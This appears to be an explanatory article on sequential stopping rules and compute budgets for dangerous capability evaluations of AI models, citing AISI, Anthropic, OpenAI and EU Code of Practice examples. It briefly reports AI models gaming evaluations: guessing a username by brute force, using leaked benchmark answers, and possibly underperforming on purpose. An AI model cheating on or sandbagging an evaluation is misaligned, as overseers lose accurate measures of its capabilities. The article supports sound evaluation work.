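# When to stop sampling in dangerous capability evaluations: sequential stopping rules under a compute budget

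## Deciding from repeated attempts, and why early looks mislead

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. Evaluators give the model a task that stands in for the real activity, let it work with a fixed set of tools, and score the outcome. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one such task, "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to carry out the rest of the attack alone.

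Developers and governments act on evaluation results. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' published policies, most developers set capability thresholds, compare results with them, and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses critical capability levels as its thresholds, and recently added "tracked" levels for significant risks that may appear at a lower capability. A wrong verdict can delay a harmless model or put a dangerous one into use without the safeguards it needs.

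### Counting successes

A model given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that one checkpoint (saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and a previously unsolved exercise called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

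Attempts at the same task vary mostly because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a weighted list of candidates. These draws may matter little in a short answer, but in a long attack a different early choice, such as which machine to scan, changes everything the model sees afterwards and may lead to a dead end. The useful quantity is therefore the success rate, p, which is the probability that a single attempt succeeds under a stated prompt, toolset and token cap (the most tokens the model may use before the evaluator stops it).

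If n attempts are independent and share the same p, the number of successes X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n attempts succeed. The number of successes has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). With p = 0.3 and n = 10, three successes is the most likely count, but its probability is only 27%. A model with this success rate fails all ten attempts 2.8% of the time and succeeds in six or more 4.7% of the time. Both assumptions can fail, because attempts that share a faulty server are not independent and p can change when the developer supplies a newer checkpoint. For example, the Mythos Preview checkpoint above did better than the one AISI had tested before it.

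The evaluator can use a hypothesis test to decide whether the number of successes is high enough to declare the capability present. The test starts from a null hypothesis, such as that the success rate is 30% or lower. The evaluator then computes the p-value, which is the probability of getting at least as many successes as observed if the rate is exactly 30%. (The "p" in "p-value" is unrelated to the success rate p.) If the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, usually 5%, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis. With ten attempts, six successes give a p-value of 4.7% and five give 15%, so the evaluator declares the capability present if at least six attempts succeed.

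The 5% level limits only the probability of a false alarm, which means declaring a capability present when its success rate is tolerably low. The evaluator may still often miss a capability, declaring it absent when its success rate is dangerously high. If the true success rate were 60%, the six-of-ten rule would miss the capability 37% of the time.

A confidence interval gives the range of success rates compatible with the count. The standard exact 95% interval is 26% to 88% for six successes in ten attempts and 7% to 65% for three, so ten attempts leave the success rate very uncertain. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) explains that the 95% describes the method: over many studies run to a fixed plan, about 95% of the intervals contain the true value. The interval for six successes includes 30%, which the test rejected, because the interval splits its 5% error rate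 between the two ends and the test puts all of it at one end.

All these figures assume that the evaluator picks a fixed sample size n beforehand, runs every attempt and looks at the results once. But the right n depends on the success rate, which nobody knows yet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, completed a harder simulated network attack in every finished run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Results this lopsided need few attempts, whereas a rate close to the threshold may need hundreds.

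Under the six-of-ten rule, an evaluator can stop after six successes or five failures without changing the verdict. Stopping before then because the results look convincing can lead to a different verdict from the one all ten attempts would have given.

### What repeated looks do to the error rate

A look is an inspection of the accumulated results at which the evaluator might stop. An evaluator might plan twenty attempts, with looks after ten and twenty, and test at the 5% level each time. The first test passes with at least six successes in ten attempts, and the second with at least ten in twenty. If the true success rate is 30%, the first test gives a false alarm 4.73% of the time and the second 4.80%. Both pass in 1.98% of evaluations. An evaluator who declares the capability present when either test passes is therefore wrong 4.73 + 4.80 − 1.98 = 7.55% of the time, even though each test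 alone has a false alarm rate below 5%.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated how the chance of a false positive grows with the number of looks. The figures below are for two equally good treatments, compared at equally spaced looks with a two-sided test at the 5% level each time.

| Number of looks | Probability of a false alarm at some look |
|---|---|
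| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

Patra and Jha got nearly the same numbers by simulating 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. Stopping at the first result below 5% gave false alarms in 19.5% of trials by the tenth look and 37.6% by the hundredth. Pocock calculated the table for normally distributed measurements but found broadly similar results for other kinds of data. The percentages shift slightly for counts of successes, because a threshold has to be a whole number.

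Each look at the results is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect, and stopping then makes the mistake final. In the twenty-attempt example, 4.73% of evaluations pass the threshold at the first look by luck. More than half of those would have fallen back below it by the twentieth attempt if the evaluator had continued.

Each look after the first raises the probability of a false alarm by less than five points, because successive looks share most of their data. The test statistic is the surplus of successes over the expected number, divided by its standard deviation. Its values after n attempts and after a larger number m have a correlation of √(n/m). Between 90 and 100 attempts the correlation is 0.95, so the later look adds very little chance of error. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts it is 0.1, so the later look is almost independent of the earlier one and has its own 5% chance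 of passing. With no limit on the number of attempts, there are always later looks that are almost independent of the earlier ones, so a false alarm is certain eventually. Because the correlation depends on the ratio n/m, the probability also rises slowly at the bottom of the table.

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the reason for stopping should affect how data are interpreted. *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013) discusses the rule of sampling until the average lies 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual mark of significance. It quotes Berger and Wolpert, who agreed that this rule can guarantee "significance" against a true null hypothesis but blamed the significance test. In their view, the evidence in a set of data does not depend on why sampling stopped. They have a point, because a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior probability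 for each possible success rate and updates it with the data, gives the same answer whatever the stopping rule. But the frequency of wrong verdicts does depend on the rule, and Patra and Jha note that some widely used default priors fail to keep false alarms rare when researchers stop as soon as the evidence looks good. An evaluator who has to tell a regulator how often the procedure errs must therefore account for the stopping rule.

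Pocock's table covers false alarms, but stopping when results look reassuring raises the probability of a miss in the same way. A model with a 30% success rate fails its first five attempts 17% of the time. If the evaluator may stop after any run of failures that looks long enough, they have many chances to misjudge a capable model as harmless.

Informal looks at the results count too. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses the common name "peeking" for checking results during collection and acting on them, and warns that it invalidates ordinary p-values and confidence intervals. Running ten attempts, finding the result unclear and adding ten more is peeking, even if the evaluator never thought of the first ten as a test. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval's coverage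 guarantee holds only at a number of queries chosen beforehand.

### Factories and hospitals

Industry and medicine each developed ways to look at results early while controlling the error rates. During the Second World War Abraham Wald, working with the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, wanted factories to accept or reject goods after inspecting fewer items. His sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, checks the evidence after each item and continues only while it lies between two boundaries. In medicine, Peter Armitage proposed that trials stop early only on results that pass a stricter test than the 5% level. Wald's test never caught on there. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because the test has no fixed end when the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. Pocock gave the more practical reasons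 that patients' responses could take months or years to appear and that trial organisers were too busy to watch every result. In a survey he reported of 40 cancer trials, 33 had analysed their data midway, but 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none. He proposed a small number of planned looks with a stricter test at each. For five looks, testing at the 1.58% level each time keeps the overall false-alarm probability at 5%.

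In one of Pocock's examples, a lymphoma trial compared two drug combinations over five looks at the data. At the first look, tumours had shrunk in 3 of 14 patients on one combination and 5 of 11 on the other. By the third, the groups were nearly level, at 18 of 40 and 17 of 36. At the fifth, they differed again, and the difference was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the stricter 1.58% level. Pocock called the apparent advantage interesting but inconclusive.

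### Why evaluators need to stop early

Attempts used to take so little compute that running too many hardly mattered. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while rapid releases leave less time to run them. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used caps of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, since lower caps can hide what a model can do. Their data include 71 hacking exercises with five attempts each, capped at 50 million tokens per attempt, so testing one model could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, at 100 million tokens each, could use a billion.

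Time may be the tighter constraint. Pilditch (2026) points out in *Knowing When to Stop* that slow evaluations leave less time to fix whatever they uncover. A new checkpoint can also force evaluators to start over. Simply running fewer attempts is a poor solution because an evaluation still needs statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks for this in threat simulations. A sequential rule saves attempts mainly where the answer is clear, leaving more of the budget for unclear cases.

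Stopping rules differ in when they allow a look at the results and in what they guarantee. The sequential probability ratio test allows a look after every attempt and stops once the results favour one of two chosen success rates strongly enough over the other. Alpha-spending functions divide the permitted false-alarm probability among looks at successive batches of attempts. Futility boundaries end an evaluation when a finding of "present" has become unlikely. Adaptive designs let the evaluator change the evaluation partway, for instance by adding attempts, under rules fixed beforehand. Anytime-valid tests keep their error guarantee whenever and for whatever reason sampling stops, but they usually need more attempts. In Patra and Jha's simulation, one such test had a 2.2% false-alarm rate over a hundred looks, but with 200 pupils per group it had detected a real effect in 21% of trials, against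 52% for a fixed-sample test of that size. Precision rules, like the one in AISI's optstop software, stop when the interval around the estimated success rate is narrow enough. Rules for pass@k concern the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which can be high even when a single attempt usually fails. For rare behaviours, the rule must set how many attempts without an occurrence are enough to stop.

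## Stating what counts as present or absent, and pricing the two errors

Before the first attempt, the evaluator has to define "present" and "absent" and decide how often each verdict may be wrong. Making these choices after seeing the results defeats any stopping rule, because an evaluator who has seen two successes in fifty attempts can pick a threshold that justifies either verdict.

### What "absent" means

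No run of failures can show that a success rate is zero. A model with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 92% chance of failing all of its first 81 attempts. "Absent" therefore means that the success rate is below a dangerous rate, p1, which the evaluator chooses in advance.

The success rate also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and compute that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that on an AI research test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools) as with the standard one. Testers with only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated the model. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), testers had to assume that outsiders might steal the model or get round its safety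 training, so they tested versions without that training. They also had to consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning (further training) and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

Even careful elicitation may miss some of a model's capabilities. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, since other prompts or longer runs could reveal more. An evaluator can allow for this by setting p1 below the success rate that would worry them. If a 20% rate would be dangerous and better tools might double the rate after testing, p1 should be 10%. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who claim a model lacks a capability need a large margin of this kind, because later improvements in scaffolds are hard to rule out.

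The conclusion also depends on the choice of task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI's former name), sets out how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer identifies ways an attacker could cause harm, derives proxy tasks from them, defines the settings for testing those tasks, and connects the results to the claim. If a proxy task is badly chosen, running more attempts reduces the sampling error but doesn't fix the mismatch between the task and the harm it stands for.

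### When one success is enough

If a model can obtain a long, randomly generated secret only by completing an attack, one verified success can't be luck. The evaluator can stop there and declare the capability present, and needs to set an error rate only for misses. If p1 is 10%, a model with that success rate has a 0.9⁴⁴ = 0.97% chance of failing 44 times in a row, so 44 straight failures would justify "absent" if the evaluator accepts a 1% chance of a miss.

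Successes need checking. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, ChatGPT Agent found a web server's username more often than other models, but OpenAI thought it had probably guessed the name by brute force instead of breaking into the machine that held it. Anthropic also found suspect successes on BrowseComp, a web search test, when a better cheating detector flagged 11 more of Claude Opus 4.6's solutions. After Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the model still solved eight.

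Where guesses, shortcuts or partial successes can count, the evaluator also needs a tolerable success rate, p0, at or below which "present" would be a false alarm. The biosecurity group SecureBio used a similar cutoff when it chose questions for ChatGPT Agent. It classed a question as hard for an earlier model, o3, if o3 had answered it correctly in at most three of ten runs.

Setting a tolerable success rate can make sense even when the successes are genuine. A thief who can try a list of stolen passwords overnight may need only one success, but an intruder whose first failure raises an alarm needs a reliable tool. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI scored one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, on single attempts because consistency helps an attacker avoid detection. For another set of exercises, it used pass@12, which requires only one success in twelve attempts.

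### The running example

Suppose a simulated intrusion ends when the model submits an administrator's password. A model that can't carry out the attack may still guess the password or find an overlooked shortcut in up to 1% of attempts, so p0 = 0.01. The evaluator considers a 10% success rate dangerous, so p1 = 0.10. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (alpha = 0.05) and a 1% chance of a miss (beta = 0.01).

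The simplest plan fixes the number of attempts and the number of successes needed for "present". Requiring more successes prevents false alarms but makes misses likelier, so the evaluator must run more attempts to compensate. The binomial formula gives these limits:

| Successes needed for "present" | Most attempts with false alarms at or below 5% | Fewest attempts with misses at or below 1% |
|---|---|---|
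| 1 | 5 | 44 |
| 2 | 35 | 64 |
| 3 | 82 | 81 |

Only the last row allows a plan that meets both limits. The smallest such fixed plan is therefore to make 81 attempts and declare the capability present if three or more succeed.

The evaluator can check both error rates with the probability of at most two successes in 81 attempts:

P(X ≤ 2) = (1 − p)⁷⁹ · [(1 − p)² + 81p(1 − p) + 3,240p²]

The 3,240 is the number of ways to choose two attempts out of 81. At p = 0.01 the formula gives 0.4520 × 2.106 = 0.952, so the chance of a false alarm (three or more successes) is 4.8%. At p = 0.10 it gives 0.0002427 × 40.5 = 0.0098, so the chance of a miss is 0.98%.

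The plan's error guarantees do not cover success rates between 1% and 10%. A model with a 3% rate gets the verdict "present" 44% of the time, and a model with a 5% rate gets it 78% of the time. An evaluator who wants to avoid calling a 5% model absent should lower p1 and budget for more attempts. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the plan could already use 8.1 billion tokens.

How refusals are scored can matter as much as the plan. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't hide a capability. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of questions in one biology test. At that rate, a model that never completed the simulated intrusion would still get the verdict "present" 97% of the time. Testing a version trained not to refuse avoids this problem.

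### Which verdict is the default

An ordinary hypothesis test makes "absent" the default, which is a poor choice for a small evaluation. With ten attempts and a 5% false-alarm limit, the evaluator would need two successes to declare the capability present. A model with a 10% success rate would get fewer than two 74% of the time, so a result of "absent" would mostly reflect the lack of data.

Reversing the burden of proof means assuming that the success rate is at least 10% until the results make that implausible. Ten failures in ten attempts aren't enough, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten 35% of the time. In the running example, the evidence required is no successes in 44 attempts, at most one in 64, or at most two in 81 (right-hand column of the table). The evaluator must choose one of these plans beforehand, since trying each in turn would give a dangerous model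 several chances to pass.

Reversing the default also changes what a developer gains from testing too little. A developer who wants a verdict of "absent" does best with a small, weak evaluation if "absent" is the default, but has to run enough attempts to overturn the default if it is "present".

Anthropic wrote this reversal into version 2.2 of its policy. If it couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it and apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic expected that this might last for a substantial period, during which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

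An evaluator who reverses the burden of proof should report one of three findings: present, absent or not ruled out. A model may get the same safeguards whether the capability has been found or just not ruled out, but a regulator needs to know which finding applies.

### Deriving the error rates from costs

The 5% and 1% limits in the running example are conventions. The evaluator can instead work out how much evidence "absent" requires from the costs of the two errors. Let q be the probability, given the results so far, that the capability is present. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Declaring "absent" has an expected cost of qM, and declaring "present" has an expected cost of (1 − q)F. "Absent" is the cheaper verdict when

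[q / (1 − q)] · (M / F) < 1

In words, the odds of presence times the cost ratio must be below 1. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for factories, under which a factory approves a production process if the probability of failure is at most F / (M + F). If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 1/101, or just under 1%.

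To see how many failures this takes, suppose that the success rate is exactly 10% if the capability is present and exactly 1% if it is absent. A failure then has a probability of 0.90 in one case and 0.99 in the other, so each failure multiplies the odds of presence by 0.90/0.99 = 10/11. Starting from even odds, after n failures and no successes, "absent" becomes the cheaper verdict when

(10/11)ⁿ · (M / F) < 1, or n > ln(M / F) / ln(1.1)

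For a cost ratio of 100, the right-hand side is 48.3, so the evaluator needs 49 failures. For a ratio of 1,000, it is 72.5, so the evaluator needs 73. Each tenfold rise in the ratio adds about 24 failures. A success multiplies the odds of presence by 0.10/0.01 = 10, so offsetting one success also takes about 24 more failures.

The same calculation shows what the running example's error limits imply about costs. For 81 attempts, the table gives the best threshold for three values of the prior odds of presence multiplied by the cost ratio.

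| Prior odds × cost ratio | Declare "present" at | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 or more successes | 4.8% | 0.98% |
| 100 | 2 or more successes | 19% | 0.20% |
| 1,000 | 1 or more successes | 56% | 0.02% |

The three-success threshold is right when the product lies between about 1.7 and 19. It would suit an evaluator who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and puts the prior odds of presence at 1 to 10, which gives a product of 10.

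If the capability is as likely to be present as absent, and a miss is still 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the three-success plan is slightly worse than applying safeguards without testing. Its 1% chance of a miss is too high at that ratio. Safeguards alone have an expected loss of 0.5 false alarms, because the capability is absent half the time. The three-success plan has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.048 + 0.5 × 0.00983 × 100 = 0.52 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to two successes reduces that to 0.20.

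These figures also show when to reverse the burden of proof. Before any attempts, the verdict "present" has the lower expected cost whenever the prior odds times the cost ratio exceed 1. A capability the evaluator thinks unlikely can still meet that condition if a miss would be bad enough compared with a false alarm.

### Invented priors and contested costs

The number of failed attempts needed to conclude that a dangerous capability is absent depends on the prior probability that the new model has it, which nobody can look up. With a cost ratio of 100, an evaluator who starts at a 90% probability of presence needs 72 failures, one who starts at 10% needs 26, and one who starts at 1% needs only one. A developer could therefore reach "absent" with almost no testing by claiming to be confident from the start that the capability is absent.

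Results from earlier models provide some evidence for the prior, but they can quickly go out of date. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. An evaluator who reused a low prior from August would have badly underestimated the November model.

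The costs are just as open to dispute, but even large disagreements have a limited effect because the required number of failures grows with the logarithm of the prior odds times the cost ratio. If one adviser puts that product at 10 and another at 10,000, they require 25 and 97 failures respectively. An evaluator can report the verdict at both ends of the range, and it will often be the same. The choice of p1 matters more. With even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100, lowering p1 from 10% to 5% raises the requirement from 49 failures to 112, and lowering it to 2% raises it to 454.

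Giving every miss the same cost is also a simplification. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), another manufacturing paper, uses fixed costs because engineers can interpret and apply them easily, but notes that costs could vary continuously with the size of the error. Missing a dangerous capability is probably much worse when the model succeeds 90% of the time than when it succeeds 10% of the time. The simplification does less harm than it might because a model with a 90% success rate almost never fails 49 times in a row.

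False alarms do harm too. When Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, it expected moderately higher computing costs and some blocking of legitimate requests. Cybersecurity safeguards can keep useful tools from network defenders. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

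False alarms are usually easier to undo than misses. Anthropic said it might remove Claude Opus 4's extra protections if further testing showed that the model didn't need them, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall every copy. This difference is a good reason to set the cost ratio well above 1, but it doesn't show whether the ratio should be 20 or 2,000.

More testing can be worthwhile even after "absent" has become the verdict with the lower expected cost. After 49 failures, with even prior odds and a cost ratio of 100, declaring "absent" has an expected cost of 0.93 false alarms. Running 24 more attempts, then declaring "absent" if all fail and "present" otherwise, lowers the expected cost to 0.29. The extra attempts are worth running if their compute and delay cost less than 0.64 of a false alarm. But delay can make the answer obsolete. Anthropic (2026) found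 that laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire bioweapons, expert probing and virology tasks. Anthropic could not rule out the capability from these results, and it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, although it had not established that the model needed them.

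OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together cross it. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated safeguards despite the uncertainty. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the approach in *Risky Business* as a model for other developers. OpenAI repeated the classification for GPT-5's reasoning model.

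In February 2026 OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity. It uses three groups of tests as "canary thresholds", or early warnings, and regards passing all of them as necessary but not sufficient for "High" capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule the capability out. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench, but it scored 87% on that test, compared with 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that gap is about three successes, and chance could easily account for it. A precautionary rule triggered by a fixed score is therefore still subject to sampling error.

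Anthropic decided the other way on a higher threshold that month. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic still concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, relying mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it might be close with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to going ahead based on a staff survey but agreed that the ASL-3 release was probably right.

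His objection is fair, because a survey has no known probability of a miss. But the verdict made little practical difference. The higher threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic prepared a report on sabotage risks to that standard, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on the disputed judgement.

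Precaution worked partly because the safeguards were affordable. Anthropic described the costs of ASL-3 as reasonable, but warned in February 2026 that the protections once planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It also found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Expensive safeguards make a false alarm more costly, which can make "absent" the default verdict again.

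Some later verdicts rested on more direct evidence. OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity but not "Critical", because in testing they failed to carry out complete attacks without help. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated outright that the model met the "Critical" threshold. The resulting safeguards included stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions and monitoring that required significant compute.

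### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how developers can comply. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary, but that regulators presume a developer who follows it complies with the Act.

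Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. They must justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may release the model only if it is. The decision must include a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation and later capability improvements, which matches setting p1 below the rate that would cause concern. Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a label such as "moderate" is enough, so the Code doesn't require a cost ratio.

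The Code calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations. Its examples of rigour include large enough samples and measurements of statistical significance and power, but it sets no value for alpha or beta and no minimum number of attempts. Its elicitation requirements are more specific. Testers must at least match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They also need enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too.

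One exception applies to models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Anthropic made a similar comparison under its own policy in May 2026, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Such a comparison needs its own error limits, because with few attempts a more capable model can easily match a weaker one's score by chance.

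The Code leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET points out that fixing the criteria beforehand at least stops them from relaxing their standards just before a release, but warns that commercial interests could outweigh caution. The developer bears the losses from a false alarm, while the public bears much of the harm from a miss, so the developer's own cost ratio is likely to be too low. Publishing p0, p1, alpha and beta before testing would let outsiders challenge those choices.

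Reporting on 2025 models was uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compared eight developers' reports with the Code's elicitation requirements and found no mention of elicitation methods in those from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would fail all of ten attempts 35% of the time, and all of fifty 0.5% of the time.

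## Dividing compute between longer attempts, more attempts and more tasks

The running example fixes the number of attempts at 81 but leaves open how long each attempt may run. A compute budget pays for longer attempts, for more attempts at each task, and for more tasks. The most an evaluation can use is

total tokens = tasks × attempts per task × token cap

A stopping rule controls only the number of attempts. The evaluator has to choose the tasks and the cap beforehand, and a poor choice of either can produce a wrong verdict even if the rule keeps both error rates within their limits.

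### What a failure at the cap shows

An attempt that runs out of tokens counts as a failure, but the model might have succeeded with a higher cap. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) treats such a run as right-censored, the statistical term for a waiting time known only to exceed some value.

Running more attempts at the same token cap improves the estimate of the success rate at that cap, but gives no information about the rate at a higher cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand attempts capped at 2.5 million tokens would presumably all have failed, giving the evaluator very strong evidence that the capability was absent, even though some models can complete the task.

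A success under a low cap, by contrast, is good evidence of what the model can do with more. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks so that it could compare models over time. Under that cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these tasks on every attempt, though each was estimated to take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A low cap can therefore be enough to show that a capability is present, but showing that it is absent requires a cap as large as the budget the claim is about.

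### How much a larger cap changes the result

McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts per task. They used a simple setup in which software replaced the earlier steps with a summary when a model's context window filled up. On five of the benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. The table compares the study's budget cap on those five with the largest budget other evaluators typically use.

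| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt | Average gain in points | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | A few |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
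| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The other two benchmarks were AISI's 71 hacking exercises and The Last Ones. All ten models tested on the exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had got stuck early, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the attack. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model has reached its limit or that little of the task is left.

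McFadyen and colleagues counted results as "still improving" if the gain over the last doubling of the budget came to at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This is a low bar, because with 355 attempts at the hacking exercises, two first successes in the second half of the token allowance are enough to meet it.

Successes that appear only at larger token budgets can change an evaluation's verdict. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks yielded a success only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of expert work, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best models AISI tested from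 roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released up to February 2026 on two simulated network attacks and found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

Evidence from other studies is more mixed. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 broke 42 of 49 first-tier targets with two hours per target and 47 with sixteen. It spent most of the extra time building and running attacks, and still could not break full-strength encryption schemes. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that most models stopped improving on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, after about 50 calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new exercises after 800 calls, so a cap based on the typical model would have missed those later solutions.

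A fixed token cap affects the hardest tasks first, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. Newer models also gain more from a large budget, so a cap that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for its successor.

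### A few long attempts or many short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each used a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It helped least on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where the average rose by 2.8 points each. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts beat one only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, because shorter attempts ran out of tokens before making progress. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with a split budget, though on only 12 problems. The comparison left out the hacking benchmarks, but a long attack is probably more like software engineering than like answering medical questions.

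An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the evaluator has 202.5 million tokens, which buy 81 attempts at 2.5 million or four at 50 million. The model succeeds 1% of the time at the low cap and 50% of the time at the high one. The chance of seeing at least one success is

81 short attempts: 1 − 0.99⁸¹ = 56%

4 long attempts: 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

When applied to the short attempts, the three-success rule gives a verdict of "absent" 95% of the time for a model that succeeds in half of all long attempts. The rule has worked as designed, because the model's success rate at 2.5 million tokens is 1%.

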